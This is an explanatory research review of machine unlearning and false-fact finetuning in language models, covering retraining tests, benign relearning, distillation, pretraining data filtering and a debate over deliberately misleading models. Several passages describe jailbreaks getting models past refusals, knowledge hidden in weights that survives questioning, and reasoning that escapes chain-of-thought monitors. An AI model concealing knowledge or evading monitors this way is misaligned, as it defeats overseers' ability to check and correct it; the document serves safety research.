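| Method | Recovery rate, pretrained facts | Recovery rate, birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Random incorrect answers | Above 88% | Below 35% |
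| Gradient difference | Above 88% | Below 35% |
| RMU | Above 88% | High |

Training on incorrect answers lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, which makes the 88% recovery rate a little less impressive. If training had cut accuracy from 70% to 62% and retraining had then had no effect, the recovery rate would still be 89%. But Deeb and Roger report that retraining brought accuracy back close to its original level for this method too, so at least some suppressed facts returned.

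The training texts might also have revealed the answers. T later showed the model hundreds of questions whose correct answer was the one option those texts had left out, so retraining could have taught it to choose whichever option it had not recently seen asserted. This rule would work on V even if the original facts were gone. But it would also have worked on the birthdays, and most of those did not come back, so this explanation is unlikely.

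More likely, training on wrong answers left most of the pretrained facts in the weights. The retraining result is the most direct evidence of incomplete erasure after any kind of false-fact finetuning, but it may not apply to synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Wrong answers that contradict one another are probably less likely to replace an original fact than the consistent story in SDF documents.

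### The correction to the birthdays data

An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays as well. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. The dataset contained a few, with a different birthday each time a name appeared. When the researchers replaced the duplicates with new people and repeated the experiment, retraining no longer recovered most of the information after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers. They do not explain why a few repeated names had such a large effect.

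A recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery. The original model probably answered almost every question correctly, since it was finetuned on the answers, so the unlearned model would have scored about a third or less. The model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2%.

This could mean that unlearning had removed the birthdays, or that retraining is bad at recovering facts of this kind. To help decide between these explanations, Deeb and Roger ran a stress test. They froze the second half of the model's layers and finetuned the first half on birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning only to the second half. The weights that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning, so they still contained the information.

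They also required the model to keep some other birthdays, so that it could not just suppress birthdays in general. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35% on the target birthdays and left it at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the target birthdays back to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

So retraining can recover finetuned birthdays when they are only hidden. This makes its failure to recover the birthdays in the main experiment better evidence that they were gone, though that experiment might have hidden them in some other way.

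Recent unlearning methods show that a low recovery rate can be hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes activations along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. They designed a method that targets minor directions instead. Combined with another recent technique, it cut accuracy on the Years questions to 31.7%, and retraining raised this to only 33.7%.

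The facts may be gone from that model, or the method may have hidden each one separately, in which case retraining on other facts would not recover them. The second explanation is possible because Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding information specific to individual examples.

Recovery may also fail because the training settings were badly chosen. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models tested, and that learning rates could be too low to recover anything or so high that they destroyed the model. A failure is informative only if the same settings recover facts from some other model.

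### Why finetuned facts may be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that finetuning changes a model superficially, so that later training can easily undo it. They tested only one set of finetuned facts, but later work also found a difference between finetuned and pretrained knowledge.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in two models that accept both images and text. It compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented people and landmarks, which they had learned through finetuning. With the same method and settings, performance on the finetuned knowledge fell sharply during the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly. The experiments measured how fast a model stops giving an answer, which could result from suppression as easily as from removal.

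They also offer a mathematical argument. To unlearn a finetuned fact with no loss of other knowledge, one could in principle return to the weights from before the finetuning. No earlier set of weights offers the same escape for a fact from pretraining. Under certain assumptions, unlearning it costs at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

in performance on other knowledge. Here γ is how far the score on the target fact has to fall, and K is the most that this score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must therefore move by at least γ/K. The constant μ measures how quickly other knowledge suffers as they move, and ε₀ limits how quickly small changes could improve it. The bound is positive when ε₀ is small enough.

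The result depends on other knowledge being damaged whichever way the weights move, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Some weights remove a finetuned fact without damaging other knowledge, but an unlearning method may not find them.

The form of the training text could matter too. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that finetuned facts were much harder to unlearn when the training text mixed them with facts the model was supposed to keep. Each birthday appeared by itself in a short sentence, whereas pretraining text usually surrounds a fact with many others.

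In false-fact finetuning, the original fact usually comes from pretraining and the implanted one from finetuning. If finetuned facts are easier to remove, the original is more likely to survive further training. This difference would also weaken experiments that use invented facts as originals, including the one suggested earlier for separating inference from memory. A false fact might overwrite Camila Flores's invented family much more easily than the law of gravity.

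### Sentence form as an explanation for recovery

To explain the recovery, Deeb and Roger propose that unlearning gives the model a general tendency to withhold certain facts, and that retraining on T removes this tendency. The return of unlearned content after finetuning on text that does not contain it is called benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose that it depends mainly on sentence form.

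The 2025 paper on the BLUR benchmark had reported that retraining restored more knowledge when the text was closer to the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's sets of retraining text differed in size, so models trained on larger sets had received more updates. They trained on each set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training. The advantage of related text then largely disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

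Their main experiment used TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors that also formed the basis of the reasoning-model study described earlier. They made a finetuned Llama 2 model unlearn ten authors, then tested whether it could give those authors' full names. They compared two kinds of retraining text:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where each was born;
- questions asking for the full names of different authors.

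They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer sentence

"Born in 1965" and "born in 1936", for example, are 12 characters long and two edits apart, so their similarity is 0.83. The name questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, while the other questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

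Retraining on name questions about different authors consistently restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored names within a few updates. The questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contained the missing names.

To find out why, the researchers separated the repeated wording of an answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name itself. Unlearning had suppressed the wording more than the name. Retraining on facts about other authors restored the wording, and the name came back with it. When the researchers reworded the target questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed both parts about equally. After 50 steps of that unlearning, retraining on name questions no longer restored the names.

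This explanation still implies that the erasure was incomplete. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name, and retraining on other authors could not have taught the model that someone born in Kuwait City was called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The dispute is over what had kept the model from giving the name before retraining.

Sentence form does not explain all of Deeb and Roger's results. They unlearned facts from plain statements in several wordings and retrained with multiple-choice questions, so retraining did not simply restore the sentences that unlearning had suppressed. The birthday results are even harder to explain by form, because almost all the birthday questions had the same form. If form were decisive, birthdays should have been the easiest facts to recover, but they were not.

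The TOFU result also suggests that finetuned facts aren't always easy to remove, since the fictional authors' names came from finetuning and still returned. The result may differ from the birthday result because TOFU has 20 questions about each author, which could tie a name to the rest of a biography, whereas each birthday was an isolated fact. The unlearning methods and their strength also differed.

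Other results suggest that the retraining text has to resemble the forgotten material in some way. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few relevant examples fully restored unlearned knowledge of hazardous subjects, while irrelevant ones did not. But biology examples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, so the two did not have to share a topic. A shared question format might be enough, or retraining might remove a block on both subjects.

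### A stricter test for implanted facts

Fabien Roger has proposed a similar test for SDF. Researchers would implant 100 false facts in a model, finetune it to distinguish the true and false versions of 50 of them, and test it on the other 50. If SDF had replaced the original facts, the model would do no better than chance on the second 50.

The proposal addresses a weakness in tests that only question the model, because a capable model that understands its situation might act as if a false fact were true without believing it. Roger thinks finetuning a model on examples of the same kind is a very efficient way to make it try to use what it knows. He expected the SDF models of the time to fail this test, as the models trained on random incorrect answers had.

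Nobody seems to have published a result for the test. Slocum and colleagues did something similar when they trained adversarial probes on some implanted facts and tested them on others, but the probes leave the model's weights unchanged.

Like those probes, the test would need to include true facts taught through the same kind of documents. Otherwise the model could get the second 50 right just by rejecting every claim in the synthetic documents.

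The number of facts also limits what the test can detect. A guesser would get about 25 of the 50 right, with a standard error of 3.5, so a score would need to reach about 32 to be clearly above chance.

### Why retraining says little about inference

RTT requires each fact to be practically impossible to work out from the others, for the same reason that the mutual-information criterion excludes guessable answers. For example, if the length of the Martian year were in T, the inverse square law could not be in V, because retraining on T would give the model a premise from which it could derive the law.

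A high recovery rate is therefore evidence that finetuning did not fully erase facts that the model has to remember. Neither a high nor a low rate measures how often a finetuned model reaches a true answer by inference. A model could lose every arbitrary fact in V, for example, and still be able to derive the law of gravity from the planets' orbits.

Some of Deeb and Roger's facts are less arbitrary than this design requires. A model that knows how electrical circuits work might deduce that the moving-coil circuit of a wattmeter needs a high resistance. Juan Carlos became king after Francisco Franco died, so a model that remembers when Franco died could work out the year. Keeping T and V independent of each other does not prevent such inferences, because the premises may be elsewhere in the model's knowledge. Some of the recovery on the pretrained datasets could therefore come from inference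 that retraining made more likely, though a model that answers without written reasoning would have to do it internally.

Researchers could measure this by putting arbitrary and derivable facts in the same V and keeping every premise of the derivable facts out of T. They would need to match the two kinds of fact for how well the model knew them before finetuning. If retraining restored more of the derivable facts, inference would be one likely cause. They could then falsify the premises and repeat the test to see whether the extra recovery disappeared.

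## What this means for how long unlearning lasts

Unlearning is of little use if the fact comes back as soon as someone rewords the question, gives the model longer to reason or trains it a little more. How to prevent this depends on why the original answer survives.

### False documents about dangerous subjects

Wang and colleagues tested their proposal for unlearning through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They finetuned models on documents that incorrectly described four dangerous subjects, including a poison and an illegal drug. The models refused when asked for help with these subjects. When the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals, the finetuned models almost always gave the false information.

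A second type of jailbreak failed on the original model but worked on the finetuned ones, which gave the false information every time. The score on HarmBench, a test of how well a model resists harmful requests, also fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The finetuning may have slightly weakened the models' refusals, which matters for any dangerous subject they still know accurately. General abilities hardly changed, and college chemistry scores did not fall for the two models the researchers checked.

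These results show which version a model gives when it stops refusing, but they don't show that the true version is gone, because a jailbreak doesn't prompt the model to doubt what it says. SDF models returned to the original facts mostly when they had to criticize a text or compare two accounts. Wang and colleagues leave open whether someone could recover the true information by cross-checking answers, and whether a model with tools could still help.

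In a separate test, putting the true account of an implanted fact in the system prompt switched multiple-choice answers to the true version but changed answers to open questions much less. Finetuning SDF models on worked mathematics problems also produced no drop in belief in the implanted facts. So ordinary further training may not undo SDF, but mathematics training is a much easier test for the implanted beliefs to survive than training a model to tell its true facts from its false ones.

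Fabien Roger has described a standard that false documents might meet without erasing anything. If a model stores both versions of a fact and can't tell which is true, having both is almost as useless as having neither. If a task depends on ten independent details and the model has one true and one false version of each, choosing at random would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. This protects less against someone with an outside source, who could check the details one at a time, and Roger warns that people might compile lists of the false facts.

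O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried false documents on a larger scale and had less success. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of 24,453 documents related to biological threats. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining for models with 6.9 billion weights.

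On multiple-choice questions, these models were slightly slower to learn the true information during retraining, but on other tests the false documents often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that rewriting each document separately failed to implant a coherent false belief. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this incoherence by giving all the documents on a subject the same universe context. Separately rewritten documents may contradict one another, as random wrong answers do. Training on random wrong answers left more than 88% of pretrained knowledge recoverable.

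The two experiments also tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents to models whose training data they had already filtered, so these models had little true knowledge to overwrite. Their result is evidence about whether false beliefs make it harder to learn the truth later, but much weaker evidence about whether SDF can replace a fact that a model already knows.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

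If the original fact is hidden in the weights, developers could keep the model's behavior and discard the weights. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. For each position in a text, the loss is

D = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability the teacher gives to the next token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's predictions reveal.

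Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed that changing a model's predictions isn't enough to make unlearning last. They trained a 100-million-weight model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then finetuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, from random weights, to match the same predictions.

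When the researchers retrained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly. The model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers while one retains much more of the unwanted knowledge, so even a very thorough set of questions could miss that knowledge.

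Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. They made these teachers with gradient difference, representation misdirection (RMU), and a method that trains the model to give every possible next token equal probability on the unwanted material. With all three, the students relearned that material more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as models trained without it.

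The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. A student can learn whatever unlearning failed to suppress in its teacher, and the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the teacher trained to spread its probability.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them through distillation:

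θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α at zero, nothing changes. Higher values made relearning slower but the repair longer. To score the result, the researchers compared performance P on the unwanted task after retraining:

robustness = (P_repaired − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

The score is 0 if the repaired model resists retraining no better than the unlearned one, and 1 if it resists as well as a model trained on filtered data. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering with 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. One of the researchers later estimated that a score of 0.5 takes about 30% of the compute.

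The method worked less well on a realistic model. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, it slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity but lowered the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, by 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

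They did not distill a model trained on false facts, and such a model might be a poor teacher. If the gravity model completed "gravity weakens with the" with "cube" 90% of the time and "square" 9% of the time, a student that matched those probabilities would learn that "square" is the main alternative. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. A student distilled from that model quickly relearned to tell them.

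Distillation also passes on facts from which the student could infer what was unlearned. If the teacher still gives the Martian year as 687 days, the student will learn that figure and could use it to derive the inverse square law. Even in the arithmetic experiment, the students could still add, and multiplication is repeated addition. They were too weak to use addition to recover multiplication, but a stronger model might be able to.

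An easier measure is to reword the unlearning text in many ways, as Yoon and colleagues did. This also sped up forgetting and reduced the harm to the model's other abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the fact has left the weights.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't retain hidden knowledge of a fact it never learned. In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats before training. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final training stage and restored the harmless ones. The stricter, keyword-only version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final one. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

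The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the answer options alone, so the researchers reported results on the remaining questions separately.

| Training data | Questions guessable from the options | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Keywords only | 49.1% | 34.7% |
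| Keywords, then a classifier in the final stage | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so on the harder questions filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. But when the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Much of their remaining accuracy probably came from comparing the options, perhaps using general biology that the filter had left in.

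The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations when it processes unwanted material. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents it from forming.

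Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't remove unwanted knowledge from a model that has already learned it. It also doesn't stop a model from using information that appears in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, though none of the defenses withstood the combination of information in the prompt and retraining. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works on general tendencies, such as using toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

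### Facts that a model can work out again

An inferred fact is harder to unlearn, because the model needs many of the fact's premises for legitimate work. To keep a model from deriving the inverse square law, developers would have to remove the planets' periods and distances, Kepler's relation between them, and probably much other astronomy. Even in Wu and colleagues' invented family tree, removing a fact so that the model could no longer deduce it also removed other knowledge.

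For dangerous subjects, the premises a model could reason from include ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues counted high-school and college biology as knowledge worth keeping, and checked that their filtered models still had it. If a filter keeps such knowledge, a capable model could still infer whatever follows from it.

Better reasoning makes this problem worse because new rules of inference expand a model's deductive closure, the set of conclusions it can reach from the same premises. Unlearning that lasts in a weak model may therefore fail in a stronger model with the same knowledge, or in the weak model itself when it has longer to think. The experiments on distillation and filtering used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what a strong reasoning model could reconstruct.

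Roger separates information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a model could recover with enough thinking time. This is close to the distinction between arbitrary and derivable facts. He thinks removing information that is hard to rediscover would be useful even if a model were very good at reasoning that it doesn't write down. He thinks removing recoverable information is still likely to help, as long as developers monitor the chain of thought.

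Monitoring helps because, after a fact is removed, a model may need many written steps to work out what it could previously recall at once, and a monitor could interrupt those steps. However, the boundary between the two kinds of information will move, and Roger doesn't expect removal to contain a system far more intelligent than people.

The experiments on written reasoning showed that short inferences may never appear in writing. In a discussion of the distillation results, one commenter also argued that a monitor that repeatedly halts forbidden reasoning would create pressure for reasoning that escapes notice. One of the researchers replied that this would not obviously happen unless developers also used the interruptions to train the model. That reply seems right about a single fixed model, but developers who keep revising their prompts and models until the alarms stop could create the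 same pressure without meaning to.

### The disagreement between Jan Kulveit and Sam Marks

After Wang and colleagues published their work, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that it was a bad idea to mislead models deliberately. He expected this to create an adversarial relationship with them and make them more paranoid and distressed. He also expected the false beliefs to be shallow. He compared the models to Soviet party members, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them on the right occasions without necessarily believing them. A model might likewise repeat an implanted claim but reject it on reflection, after noticing that its source sounded artificial.

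Sam Marks, who worked on the SDF research, replied that how deep the beliefs went was an empirical question. The training documents looked like web pages rather than chats, yet the model also adopted their claims in conversation, so it had not simply learned what its chatbot persona should say. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked for the truth, it still couldn't identify which of its beliefs were false.

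Kulveit agreed that the question was empirical but doubted that such beliefs would remain stable as models got better at examining their own thinking. He pointed out that people can sometimes lead a model to question other statements it has learned to repeat, such as the claim that it has no goals.

Later results partly support both Marks and Kulveit. Slocum and colleagues concluded that SDF "often (but not always)" implants genuine beliefs. The plausible false facts mostly survived challenges and longer reasoning, which favors Marks's view, but the egregious ones were often shallow, as Kulveit expected. How long unlearning lasts therefore depends heavily on whether a false account of a dangerous subject is plausible given the surrounding science the model has learned. A subtly wrong account should last longer than an absurd one, but it is also more likely to mislead someone with a legitimate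 question.

Marks accepted that Kulveit's concerns about trust applied to widely used models, though less to models that stay in a laboratory. He thought developers could remove most of the harm by telling the model about the technique, even without revealing which facts were false. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some false information to hinder anyone planning to make a weapon. Students would probably still trust the professor on other matters.

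Wang and colleagues make the same recommendation for any widely deployed model, and add that the developer should also tell the public. They note that current models often express discomfort about learning false information, and that a model that expects people to alter its beliefs may stop trusting what they tell it.

Disclosure did not reassure Kulveit. In a passage he said AI models had mostly written, he argued that finetuning is one of the few channels a model has reason to trust, unlike pretraining text, which inevitably contains lies. If developers admit to putting falsehoods in that channel, the model might doubt everything it learned there. He also questioned whether developers could limit the practice to research models, since a deployed model may suspect it is being tested in a lab. Marks found this last point difficult and said he was uncertain about it.

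The evidence on side effects is mixed. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF made models more likely to treat invented things as real, which looks more like credulity than paranoia. If the link between surviving belief and misalignment also holds for SDF, shallow false beliefs would be a safety problem as well as weak unlearning.

Disclosure also gives the model a reason to doubt what it learned. But general warnings of this kind hardly changed the answers of SDF models, so disclosure seems to weaken the unlearning only a little in the models tested so far. It might have a larger effect on models that reason better.

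### What a claim about durability should report

Anyone who claims that unlearning lasts should say what type of fact the model lost and report results for arbitrary and derivable facts separately. Where the model learned the facts also matters, since facts from finetuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. None of the studies by Wang, O'Brien, Lee and their colleagues sorted its material by how easily a model could derive it.

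The amount of reasoning matters for the same reason. A result from models that answered immediately doesn't apply to a model that can reason for thousands of tokens or look things up before answering. Researchers should report the reasoning limit and the available tools, and test the same questions with and without reasoning and tools.

A claim that unlearning survives retraining needs to state the training text, the number of steps, the range of learning rates and the attacker's best result. O'Brien and colleagues compared their work with ten earlier studies of hazardous biology, whose longest retraining runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. A method can withstand 8 steps of retraining and still fail after 100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone able to run that many could run more. They think finding good training text may be the greater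 obstacle for attackers, since the hazardous-knowledge benchmark they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to build.

The choice of retraining text changes what the test measures, so a method could pass one retraining test and fail another. O'Brien, Lee and their colleagues retrained models on the unwanted material itself, which would eventually teach it to any model. A method therefore succeeds if its model relearns the material no faster than a model that never learned it. Deeb and Roger's retraining test (RTT) avoids teaching the material directly by retraining on other facts.

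Finally, researchers should report what else the model lost, including knowledge close to the target. An average score over dozens of subjects can miss this damage, because it might barely change even if the model lost much of its orbital mechanics. An informative claim about the gravity model could read, with invented figures: "After 10,000 steps of retraining on other facts, and with up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the model recovered none of 100 arbitrary facts more often than a model that never learned them. It worked out 30 of 100 derivable facts, and its score on related physics fell by four points."
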